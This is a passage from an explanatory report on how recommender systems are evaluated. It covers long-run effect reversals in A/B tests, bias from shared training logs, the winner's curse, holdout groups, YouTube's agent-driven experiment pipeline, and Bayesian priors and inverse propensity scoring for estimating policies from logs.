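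In all three cases, a company that judged by the early result would have made the wrong choice, even if it cared only about activity. In the Facebook ranking test, the scores for clickbait and "ads farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertising) mattered most.

A delayed change in how often people return is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose demoting poor videos immediately reduces a service's watch time by 0.8%, but watch time then rises by 0.1% a week as more people come back. It will be down 0.5% after three weeks, level after eight and up 0.5% after thirteen, so a service that tested the change for only two weeks would reject it.

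In one test, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that judged the test by the number of searches might have mistaken the extra effort for success.

Heavy monetisation can raise revenue at first and then drive users away. A team can easily miss this loss if it averages only over people who are still active. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds an advert between streams. The researchers took 14 days of real click records from 41,768 users, then added an early rise in clicks and a gradual loss of about a fifth of the treated users. An ordinary one-week analysis found that clicks rose by 0.32 on average. The estimated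 long-run effect per active user was only 0.02, but the total clicks expected from each user in future fell by 0.70 because so many had left. Because the researchers built the departures into the simulation, it demonstrates the mistake but not how often companies make it. A team can avoid the mistake by averaging over everyone it originally assigned and counting zero for those who have left.

Pricing tests can mislead because people buy at different times. If a higher price for August puts off travellers who book in May, a test in May will count the lost bookings but not the rooms that sell in July. The home-rental company Airbnb found that this kind of bias can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

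Nobody knows how common reversals are. Participants thought that published work exaggerates their frequency, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. But long tests are also a biased sample, because companies reserve many of them for their most important changes and stop tests early when the results are clearly bad. A policy that starts badly and later recovers, as YouTube's did, will often be stopped before it can recover. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the view that reversals are rare is based largely on the experience of people who work at the platforms.

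Short tests can also over-represent frequent users. A one-week test reaches nearly everyone who uses a service daily but perhaps a quarter of those who open it once a month. If occasional users respond differently, adding more people to a one-week test will not correct the result.

### A returning user is not necessarily a satisfied one

These studies define the long run mostly by retention, activity or revenue. The Netflix comparison measured one outcome over two periods, so close agreement shows that early behaviour predicts later behaviour, but it is little evidence of user value. In the model of impulsive and planning selves, users may keep returning even when other content would serve them much better, and a longer test would record them as retained.

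In principle, a test can compare survey answers in the same way as clicks. But Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical test to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a test needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² answers per group, or about 157,000. With a response rate of 2%, the company would have to survey almost 8 million people in each group. If a test shows no significant change in survey answers, it may therefore still have missed a small effect on many people.

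In an unusually long test, Facebook showed no adverts in the news feeds of a random group of users for nine years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this test to measure how much people valued access to Facebook, comparing 53,083 users with and without adverts. The method involved having people deactivate their accounts, with incentives designed so that giving an honest valuation was their best strategy. The valuations did not differ significantly between the groups.

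The price people demand to give up an app is a much closer measure of user value than a count of visits. It is still imperfect, because someone who struggles to stop using an app may demand a high price. The test also changed the advertising, not the choice of posts, so it is not evidence that changes to a recommender leave users equally well off. Four of the study's seven authors work at Meta.

### Two recommenders, one pool of data

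Even a long test can be misleading if each policy is trained on data from the other. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), a study of online advertising auctions, reports that companies normally train both policies on the same pooled logs. Suppose the new policy tries out unfamiliar videos on group B. Some turn out to be popular, the old policy's model learns this from the shared logs, and group A starts to see them too. The old policy improves without the risk of trying out unfamiliar videos itself, so the test understates the new policy's advantage.

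Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a test of a new policy on a large recommender. The test assigned whole countries to each policy, 25% of them to the new one, which reduces interference between friends because most friends live in the same country. The new policy promoted recently published content. Consumption of recent content also rose more in control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries, even though the policy in the control countries had not changed. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference.

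One would expect this if data from the treated countries were influencing recommendations elsewhere. But Brennan and colleagues compared behaviour before and during the test, and behaviour in countries with similar tastes may have changed in similar ways for other reasons. They describe the evidence as not fully rigorous. In their simulations, with 100 users and 1,000 items, the bias sometimes made a policy's apparent success rate almost ten times the true one.

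Shared data can also hurt a policy, as it did in the earlier simulation of a model that lacked a feature. Zheng and Zhao give this as another reason small tests tend to favour the old policy, which produces most of the training data. They report that changes to ranking objectives and training weights had small positive effects before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards, but they don't give the figures.

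### When the wrong system wins

A company may be able to tolerate a wrong estimate of the size of an effect as long as the better policy still comes out ahead. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when it does. In their running example, a platform recommends one of several cleaning companies to each user, who hires it and leaves a rating. The platform starts without any ratings. It measures a system's performance over T users by its regret, the total rating lost by not always recommending the best company:

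R_T = Tμ\* − (Y₁ + … + Y_T)

Here μ\* is the best company's average rating and Y_t is the rating from user t. Lower regret is better.

A greedy system always recommends the company with the highest average rating so far. Suppose there are two companies, and each rating is either 1 or 0. The good company gets a 1 from 80% of users and the bad one from 20%, the rates Li and colleagues use in their simulations. After one rating each, there is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the good company has a 0 and the bad one has a 1. The greedy system will then never recommend the good company again, because the bad company's average stays above zero. Each further user loses 0.6 on average. This mistake adds about 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per user to the expected regret, so the total grows in proportion to the number of users, T.

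An exploring system avoids this trap by sometimes recommending a company that does not have the best average rating. Li and colleagues study two types. One recommends a company at random with a probability that falls as ratings accumulate, and the other gives a bonus to companies with few ratings. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much they explore, and 0 is the best setting in the long run. The table shows how fast regret grows when each system runs alone, and when a greedy system and an exploring one serve equal numbers of users and share all their ratings.

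| System | Alone | Sharing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | T | No more than a constant |
| Exploring, α = 0 | log T | log T |
| Exploring, α between 0 and 1 | T^α | T^α |

The exploring system is far better over a long period when each system runs alone, but the greedy one looks better in the test. The greedy system receives the results of the other system's experiments, so it soon finds the good company, and only the exploring system's users have to try the bad one for the sake of learning. The test is therefore expected to favor the wrong system, and the company running it launches a system that did well only because the other one was running beside it.

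The greedy system's regret stays below a constant if the other system is very likely to recommend the best company at least a certain number of times, which grows only with log T. In simulations with 100 users per system, averaged over 10,000 runs, the greedy system again did worse than the other system when each ran alone and better when they shared data.

The expected sign of the comparison is correct when one system is worse because it explores too much. If one system has α = 0.2 and the other has α = 0.7, the second keeps recommending bad companies more often than necessary, whatever data it receives, so it has higher regret both alone and in a test with shared data. A company can therefore trust the expected sign when both systems explore enough, but the sign may be wrong if one of them explores too little.

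Li and colleagues state this as a general observation, but they prove it only for particular systems. Their model also gives every user the same tastes and starts each system with no data. A real company would launch the winner with all the test logs, so it might notice no loss at first. The loss would appear later, as new items arrived and nobody tried them. Still, many recommenders resemble the greedy system, because they show the highest-scoring items and retrain on the responses. If a company tests removing deliberate exploration, shared data could make the removal look like an improvement.

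### A warning sign during the launch

Companies usually launch a new policy in stages, giving it to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half. Li and colleagues suggest using these stages as a check. If the new policy is better, the average result across both groups combined should improve as its share grows. If the new policy beats the old one in the comparison but the overall average falls, the new policy may be relying on data from the old policy.

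In this invented example, the new policy leads at every stage:

| Share of users on the new policy | Sales per 1,000 users, new policy | Sales per 1,000 users, old policy | Sales per 1,000 users overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 52 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 50% | 51 | 49 | 50.0 |
| 90% | 47 | 46 | 46.9 |

The last column is a reason to stop the launch and investigate, but a team that looked only at the gap between the groups would continue it.

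The check needs almost no extra work, but it compares different periods, so seasonal changes in sales could trigger a false alarm or hide a real problem. The proof for the greedy system guarantees only that the overall result worsens at some point as the launch goes from 0% to 100%. Because a small amount of exploration is enough to support a greedy system, the decline might not appear until the launch is almost complete. A company could reduce that risk by keeping a small group on the old policy and excluding its data from the new policy's training.

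### The price of separating the groups

One remedy is to train each policy only on data from its own group, but a policy tested on 1% of users then learns from 1% of the data, while its rival learns from the other 99%. Equal groups make the comparison fairer, but both models still have less data than they would after a full launch, and the shortage may hurt one more than the other. The company also has to maintain two versions of every model and count that feeds into the ranking, which Zheng and Zhao warn can be prohibitively expensive at scale.

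Brennan and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. One assigns everyone in a cluster of similar users, such as a country, to the same policy, so that less of the relevant data crosses between groups. It keeps all the data, but its estimates are less precise, and the groups still influence each other somewhat because their tastes overlap. The other divides the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own part of the catalogue. In the main simulations, all three methods reduced the bias. Dividing both users and items generally worked best and clustering worst, though the ranking depended on the systems being compared.

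Dividing the catalogue can itself reduce viewing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. They gave every group the same policy and changed only the share of creators whose content it could see. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time spent viewing exploration content (new material from creators the viewer did not already follow) by 12.3% and the number of stories people watched to the end by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about ten times smaller, but such tests usually aim to measure exploration content.

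A huge catalogue does not necessarily solve the problem. Shen and colleagues model a viewer's experience as the quality of the best match among n available items. If very good matches become rare quickly enough (an exponential distribution), keeping a fraction p of the items lowers the expected quality of the best one by about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

Keeping a tenth of the items costs 31% when n is 1,000 and 16% when n is a million. But if exceptionally good matches are more common, so that the chance of exceeding quality x falls only as x^(−a), the loss in a large catalogue approaches

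1 − p^(1/a)

This does not depend on n. With a = 10, keeping a tenth of the items causes a loss of about 21% on any large platform. The results at Snap are consistent with this second case but don't rule out other explanations.

An equal loss of content in both groups does not by itself favour either policy. But the test then compares the policies on a smaller catalogue than they will have at launch, and one may work better with a small catalogue. The Instagram Reels experiment on creators could have had this problem because it used small separate groups.

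Another option is to switch all users back and forth between the two policies. This avoids having two groups at the same time, but a purchase under one policy may result from a recommendation made under the other. Demand also changes between periods, for example when rain increases umbrella sales.

The advertising company Dable tried a compromise between sharing and splitting the logs. Its system trains the new model on a record from the old one only if the new model would have ranked the same advert near the top and would not have bid much less for the space. This removes records that the new model would have been unlikely to produce itself. In live auctions, models trained this way came closer to the click rates and costs per click of an interference-free reference model than models trained on fully shared or fully separate logs did. The best thresholds depended on the setting, so Oh and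 colleagues recommend that each company search for its own.

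## Choosing proxies by repeated testing

Recommender teams run A/B tests in a long series, with the winner of each test becoming the baseline for the next. Even a perfectly run test settles only one comparison, but the series as a whole is a search for policies that do well on the test metric.

The test metric can become a target even if no model trains on it. If a video service launches every change that raises watch time, then after a hundred launches its policy has been selected for watch time a hundred times. A change that makes videos harder to stop watching passes the test as easily as one that finds videos people enjoy more. Goodhart's law can therefore apply to the test metric as well as to the pseudo-utility.

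### Screening candidates offline

Live tests take weeks and need many users, so teams can run them on only a few candidates. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* describes evaluation as a funnel in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates before live testing. If the offline metric predicts live results poorly, the team may discard its best ideas without knowing it.

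The German online retailer OTTO tested which offline metrics predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one neural network to predict both a shopper's next click and whether she would order the clicked item. An adjustable setting controlled the weight of each task, so the same model could supply five policies. For two weeks in 2024, each policy served a fifth of users and produced about 5.3 million impressions.

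They computed three offline metrics for each policy: recall at 20, "order density" (the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order), and the product of the two. The table shows roughly how much each live result changed when an offline metric rose by 1%.

| Offline metric | Live result | Change | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at 20 | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
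| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Product of the two | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall at 20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Each metric predicted the result it was meant to predict, but a team that screened by recall alone would have favoured policies with fewer orders per click. At OTTO, the extra clicks more than made up for this in units sold. The intervals are small, but all five policies lay along one trade-off, where higher recall came with lower order density, so the rows of the table are not independent findings. The experiment also doesn't show that recall would correctly rank two different models, which is what screening usually requires.

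Other studies found weak agreement between offline and live results. Wilm and Normann cite several, including a 2014 study of the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, in which recommending the most popular stories performed best offline and worst live. Offline evaluations can even give conflicting results. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared results on sparse and dense data and found that agreement depended strongly on the dataset and the evaluation setup.

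Offline estimates seem more reliable when they use recorded responses to partly random recommendations. Netflix's estimates of this kind accounted for 82% of the variation across 11 tests of homepage rows. In some conditions, offline estimates may even be better than a live test for choosing between policies. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar policies. The usual comparison of group averages picked the worse policy 27% of the time. An offline method that reweighted the old policy's logs did so only 9% of the time, although its estimates of the individual policies were less precise.

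The explanation lies in the variance of the difference between the two estimates:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Both offline estimates come from the same logs, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. In an A/B test the two groups are independent, so the covariance is zero and the errors don't cancel in this way. The simulation shows that a noisy live test can often lead to keeping the wrong policy, but it tests only one setting, and the offline method needs logs that cover what the new policy would show.

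### Why winners look better than they are

A test result is the true effect plus noise. Teams launch the policies with the best results, and noise has, on average, inflated those results, so the measured gains of launched policies tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives several definitions. The most relevant here is the gap between the chosen option's estimated effect and its true effect.

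*Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper by Kessler at Amazon, applies the arithmetic of selecting items by a noisy score to launches. If candidates have no effect on average, the expected true gain is the observed gain multiplied by σ² / (σ² + τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and τ is the standard error of the test. If σ and τ are both 0.05%, the multiplier is one-half, so an observed gain of 0.10% implies an expected true gain of 0.05%. The candidate also has about an 8% chance of having no benefit or doing harm. If the team has used up its best ideas and σ falls to 0.02%, the same observed gain implies an expected true gain of only 0.014%.

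The excess adds up over many launches. If the team tests 1,000 candidates with σ and τ at 0.05% and launches every one with a statistically significant gain, it will launch about 83. Their observed gains will total about 10.8%, but their true gains only 5.4%. Another 1,000 tests of the same size would double both totals and the gap between them. Larger tests would reduce the error.

Selection can also mislead a company about which test metric to use. Netflix cares about long-term outcomes such as retention, but a single test can rarely detect a change in them, so its teams use a more sensitive metric to decide what to launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) considers how to choose that metric from past tests. The obvious method is to add up, for each candidate metric, the retention gains of the versions that teams would have launched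 by using it.

Clickbait shows what can go wrong. People who click a lot also tend to keep their subscriptions. If chance puts more of them in the group that gets extra clickbait, both clicks and retention will look higher there, even if the clickbait did nothing for retention. Clicks then seem to be a good guide to retention when the two have merely shared the same luck. In the simplest version of the model,

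true return ∝ Λ

estimated return ∝ Λ + 2Ω/M

where Λ is the covariance between the true effects on the two measures, Ω is their covariance across individual users, and M is the number of users per group. With the default values in the paper's simulation, including a million users per group, the two terms are equal and the estimate is twice the true return.

Chou and colleagues avoid this by splitting the users in each test, choosing the winner with one part and measuring its gain with the rest. They applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests. A new launch rule, based mainly on a new measure, would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term metric by an estimated 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the rule. The researchers had also tried several other rules, so selection may have somewhat inflated the 33%.

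### Harms too small for any one test

Companies try to prevent damage with guardrail metrics, which a new policy must not make worse. Under the launch rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a new policy must pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, which means the data must rule out a decline larger than a set margin. This limits the harm from each launch, but smaller declines can still add up over many launches.

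Suppose each of 50 launches lowers users' average satisfaction by 0.002 standard deviations. A test would need about 3.9 million survey answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one such decline. If the tests allow declines of up to 0.01 standard deviations, all 50 launches could pass. Together they would lower satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations. A comparison with about 1,600 answers per group could detect that decline, but only if some users had been kept on the version that preceded all 50 launches.

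Effects on satisfaction that are too small for a test to detect can add up to harm when changes that raise the test metric consistently tend to lower satisfaction. This could happen if the easiest ways to increase watch time also leave people slightly less satisfied. If the changes are as likely to raise satisfaction as to lower it, the effects will mostly cancel out, and if they tend to raise it, users will gain more than any test detects.

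Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* explains that teams at the online marketplace often launch changes with little or no measured effect, provided the changes don't hurt key metrics and other evidence, such as user research, supports them.

### Comparing the sum with a holdout

A holdout measures the total effect of the changes directly. The company withholds all new changes from a small random group for months, then compares that group with everyone else. Etsy excludes 8% of its traffic from experiments each quarter. At the end of the quarter, it gives half of that traffic all the changes it has adopted and compares the two halves for several weeks. The combined effect generally differs from the sum of the changes' separate effects, although Etsy doesn't say by how much.

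GrowthBook reports that at Airbnb, the summed gains from separate tests were twice the holdout result, and still 1.3 times that result after a correction for selection. If these figures are right, selection accounted for about 70% of the excess. The report is second-hand and GrowthBook sells holdouts as a product, but the overstatement is similar in size to Kessler's estimate for Amazon. Kessler used a statistical correction rather than a holdout, and found that the true total for features launched in 2023 was nearly 60% below the simple sum. The correction also halved one product group's share of the total, so the winner's curse can distort which teams a company rewards.

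Changes can also interfere with each other. In a hypothetical example from Etsy, one team makes the navigation bar orange and another makes the shopping-cart icon orange, so shoppers can no longer find the cart. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that holdouts at the company have revealed cases where changes that each tested positive had a negative combined effect over months. It gives no figures and appears on the website for Spotify's testing software. Eppo, another vendor, considers such worries overblown, citing evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions between tests are rare and tiny. The Airbnb figures are more consistent with Eppo's view, since most of the excess disappeared after a correction that does not account for interactions.

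In Netflix's 60-day holdout in 2025, two months of improvements to its recommender raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues say Netflix had tested each change separately, but they do not publish the sum of those results for comparison.

### YouTube's automated search

YouTube has automated most of this process. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes how language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the recommender, write the code, train the new models and test them on live users. It formulates the task as two nested problems:

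θ\*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Φ\* = argmax over Φ of M(θ\*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The first line describes ordinary training, which finds the model weights θ that minimise the error on a proxy objective, given the logs D and a configuration Φ. The configuration includes the training algorithm, the neural network's structure and the reward definition. The second line describes the search across A/B tests for the configuration whose trained model does best on the business metrics M while keeping costs G, such as training time, within a limit C. The paper describes the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction, but the search optimises only M, and the paper does not name the metrics.

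Two agents, which are language models that use software tools, share a journal of every past configuration and its results. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on stored data. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates and decides which should enter or leave live testing. Its instructions list the business metrics in order of importance and set guardrails, such as not letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%.

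One part of the offline agent rewrites the reward, so it can change the pseudo-utility itself. It first queries user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It then writes a new formula for the score that the ranking model learns to predict. The agent can't compare two such formulas by training error, because a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one with a harder task. Instead, it uses another proxy, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches. The agent's most notable discovery was a reward that multiplies the existing formula by a new factor that depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site.

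The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers did the work by hand. Language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months. These are the main improvements on one major part of YouTube, with 95% intervals for the site-wide metric:

| Change | Site-wide metric | Metric for that part of YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% |
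| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% |
| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% |

On average, the system's improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric. The agent used only live tests to find the new reward settings in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without success. The refined network structure is a less convincing success. Other changes in the table with similar local gains raised the site-wide metric by about 0.06%, so this change may have mostly moved activity from one part of YouTube to another.

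Selection may have inflated the other gains. The intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.015% to 0.02%, so most of the site-wide gains are about three or more standard errors above zero. If YouTube had tested 100 changes a week on live users for six months and none had any effect, three or four would have appeared at least three standard errors above zero by chance. The paper does not report how many candidates reached a live test. A repeat test on new users would show whether selection inflated the gains.

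Engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end. The agents handle everything in between, including deciding which experiments to stop. Engineers presumably also choose the business metrics and guardrails, and the paper predicts that this kind of work will become a larger part of their job.

### Faster correction, stronger pressure

Frequent tests can expose a bad proxy sooner. YouTube's offline agent has access to earlier live results, so it can abandon a line of changes that looks good on stored data but keeps failing with users. A wider search also finds better candidates despite the winner's curse. With σ and τ both at 0.05%, the candidate that tests best out of ten has an expected true gain of 0.05%, and the one that tests best out of a hundred has 0.09%. Their observed gains would be 0.11% and 0.18%.

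But these are gains in the test metric, and a wider search also has more chances to find changes that raise the metric without serving users. A system that can rewrite the reward has more ways to find such changes than one that only tunes the training algorithm. A reward based on active engagement might favour videos that people care about, or videos that provoke them. The final human review offers little protection if the engineers look at the same metrics that the agents were told to raise.

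Whether faster testing helps users therefore depends on how the changes that win tests affect user value. A company could investigate this with a holdout group and a measure not used in training or launch decisions. The Netflix holdout comes fairly close. Users with the improved recommender gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter). Both outcomes fell slightly as a share of the titles they played, although the balance of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that users were also starting some less appealing titles they would otherwise have skipped. The results are mildly encouraging, but neither measure is an independent check, because Netflix uses both ratings and viewing time to train its recommender.

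## Methods that tie the objective closer to the outcome

YouTube's agents search faster than engineers can, but they still find objectives by proposing one and testing it. A team can also use evidence about outcomes to build the objective or to choose the metric for its tests. Two narrow remedies of this kind appeared earlier in this report. Meta and Kuaishou train their rankings partly on survey answers, and subtracting each item's average score removes some of the error from a collaborative reward. The four methods below are more general.

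| Method | Evidence it uses | Gap it narrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model with a heuristic as its starting belief | Recorded responses, plus browsing data or text where responses are scarce | Pseudo-utility to test metric |
| Estimating a new policy from logs | Recorded responses and the old policy's probabilities | Pseudo-utility to test metric |
| Surrogate index | Long-run results of past users or past experiments | Test metric to user value, but only as far as long-run behaviour reflects user value |
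| Long-running holdout with several measures | Months of behaviour and survey answers from a random group | Test metric to user value |

### The heuristic as a starting belief

Rohde proposes that teams predict rewards directly and use the old pseudo-utility only as a prior, the estimate a statistical model starts from before it has any reward data. Logged responses outweigh the prior when there are many of them, but the model still relies on co-occurrence or text when there are none.

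Suppose co-occurrence suggests a click rate of μ for an item, and the team gives that guess the same weight as s real showings. After n showings and k clicks, the estimated click rate is

(sμ + k) / (s + n)

In this invented shop, each guess has the weight of 500 showings:

| Item recommended to phone buyers | Click rate suggested by co-occurrence | Showings | Clicks | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
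| Case | 4.0% | 2,000 | 30 | 2.0% |
| Headphones | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Repair guide | 1.0% | 2,000 | 75 | 3.2% |

Co-occurrence ranks the case first and the guide last, but the responses reverse that order. The shop has never recommended the headphones, so they keep their original score. If the team had given each guess the weight of 50,000 showings, the estimates would be 3.9% for the case and 1.1% for the guide, and the shop would keep recommending the case. The rewards should also count only sales that the recommendations caused, or the model will favour items that people would have bought anyway.

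The example treats each item separately, which wastes data. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that a model with a separate prior for every item learns nothing about one item from responses to another. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) uses structured priors, so that responses to one item also inform estimates for related items.

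BLOB, the model by Sakhi and Rohde, does this with embeddings. It first learns an embedding ω for each user and ψ for each item from browsing sessions. A second model then predicts the chance of a click on item a as

σ(β_a·ω + b_a)

where b_a is the item's general appeal, β_a is a new embedding for its role as a recommendation, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Before any clicks arrive, the model expects β_a to be a multiple of ψ_a, so it recommends whatever people browse together. It learns the size of the multiple from the clicks. The prior also assumes that similar items get similar responses, and that similar users respond alike, so a click on one tent raises the estimates for other tents.

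Sakhi and Rohde tested BLOB in the RecoGym simulator, where they could control how well browsing predicts clicks. In one condition, browsing was a perfect guide to clicks. In the other, the simulator swapped click behaviour between products, which made browsing misleading. The table shows simulated click rates for one of two similar versions of BLOB.

| Method | 100 products, good guide | 100 products, misleading guide | 1,000 products, good guide | 1,000 products, misleading guide |
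| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 1.09% | 1.11% | 1.13% | 1.12% |
| Response logs only (logistic regression) | 1.37% | 1.21% | 1.26% | 1.30% |
| Browsing logs only | 2.42% | 0.76% | 2.42% | 1.13% |
| BLOB | 2.42% | 1.57% | 2.40% | 1.51% |

BLOB lost almost nothing when browsing was a good guide and outperformed the other methods when it was not, but with a misleading prior it kept only about a third of its advantage over random choice. The logs also made the test easier, because the old policy explored 30% of the time, compared with 1% in Rohde's own example of a realistic system.

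### Learning from the whole slate

The other half of Rohde's proposal is to stop discarding information about the response. If a user clicks the second of five items, a model that records only "click" loses the fact that she preferred that item to four others. Aouali, Ait Sidi Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Rank and Reward*, present a model that uses both facts. For a slate of K items, it gives a score θ₀ to "no click" and a score θ₁ to θ_K to each position, then turns the scores into probabilities:

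P(click on position j) = θ_j / (θ₀ + θ₁ + … + θ_K)

The score θ₀ depends on how active the user generally is and how visible the slate is, but not on the items. Each item's score combines how well the item suits the user with a boost for its position and an allowance for accidental clicks. In the paper's illustration, a technology fan clicks 9% of the time on a slate showing a phone and a microphone, and 3% of the time on one showing a shoe and a pillow. Item quality changes the click rate by only six percentage points, so a model that fails to separate it from the user's general activity can predict clicks well and still recommend badly.

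The model picks the items with the highest scores and puts the best one in the best position. This takes little time even for a large catalogue, because it avoids searching through all possible slates. However, the method assumes that items don't affect each other's value, so a slate of five near-identical phones isn't marked down for repetition.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 items and slates of up to eight, the model earned more clicks than the alternatives, including versions that used only the click or only the choice of item. But the simulator generated clicks with the model's own formula, which gave the model an advantage. A second test used viewing histories from the streaming site Twitch. Simulated users could click only on items from the hidden half of their histories, so the test rewarded session completion, the proxy that Sakhi and Rohde had criticised.

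Neither BLOB nor the slate model was tested on live users in these papers, and Rohde's proposal contains no experiments. Neither paper tested the full combination either. The slate model has no prior, and Aouali and colleagues describe adding one as the natural next step.

### Priors in live tests

Simpler priors have reached live users. Naver Webtoon, a Korean comics service, recommends readers' comments to draw people into new comics. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes the service's system, in which a language model scores each comment and that score carries the same weight as 40 showings. The system then draws a random click rate for each comment from the range consistent with the evidence so far, and shows the ten comments with the highest draws. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, occasionally shows comments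 whose click rates are still uncertain.

The four-week test had about 595,000 users in each of three groups. One group's prior adjusted for whether a comment would appeal more to men or women, another's favoured comments that expressed what was distinctive about a title, and the control group's prior contained no information. For comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings, the two language-model priors raised the click rate by 9.5% and 7.8% respectively. Across all comments, the first had no significant effect (+1.5%, with an interval from −0.5% to +3.6%) and the second lowered the click rate by 5.7%. People who clicked under the second prior were slightly more likely to start reading, but reads per comment shown still fell by about 4%.

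Comments with more than 200 earlier showings still got 4.2% fewer clicks under the second prior, although responses were supposed to correct a bad prior. One likely reason is that the system counted only the last seven days and kept separate counts for eight age and gender groups. The median comment had 12 showings in a week, so a prior worth 40 showings could outweigh the responses indefinitely.

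The control may also have been too weak. An uninformative prior makes every click rate equally likely, which implies an average of 50%, while the actual rate was under 2%. Any lower starting guess might have helped. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested such a correction on game thumbnails at Roblox. They set the prior for a new thumbnail so that its random draw had a 3% or 10% chance of beating the current best thumbnail's draw. In a 20-day live test, this raised the rate of qualified plays by up to 0.20%. But the old system also threw away its data on existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so some of the gain may have come from keeping that data.

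### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Inverse propensity scoring estimates how a new policy would have performed without showing it to anybody. It reweights the responses to the old policy:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ r_i × π(a_i | x_i) / π₀(a_i | x_i)

Here r_i is the reward in record i, x_i is the situation and a_i is the item shown. The old policy showed that item with probability π₀, and the new policy would show it with probability π. If the new policy would show an item twice as often as the old one, each response to that item counts double.

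Suppose the old policy recommends a phone case 90% of the time and a repair guide 10% of the time, and the new policy would recommend them 20% and 80% of the time:

| Item | Showings | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case | 900 | 18 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 4 |
| Repair guide | 100 | 4 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | | 36 |

The old policy's click rate was 2.2%, and the estimate for the new one is 3.6%. The method is right on average, provided the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one would. But most of this estimate comes from four clicks on the guide. Chance could easily have produced two more or two fewer, which would have changed the estimate to 5.2% or 2.0%.

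The problem is far worse with a large catalogue. In their 2021 position paper, Aouali and colleagues consider a billion records, 1,000 equally common situations and just over a million items, with an old policy that explores 1% of the time. For each situation, the logs contain about 10,000 exploratory showings spread over a million items. If 1% of those showings lead to a click, around 100 items will have one click from a single showing. The old policy had a one-in-100-million chance of showing any given one of these items, so a policy that always shows it gets an estimated click rate of 10,000%. The policy with the highest estimate will therefore be one that shows these lucky items. Teams can cap the weights, but whether an item with one click from one showing beats the existing system then depends on the cap they choose.

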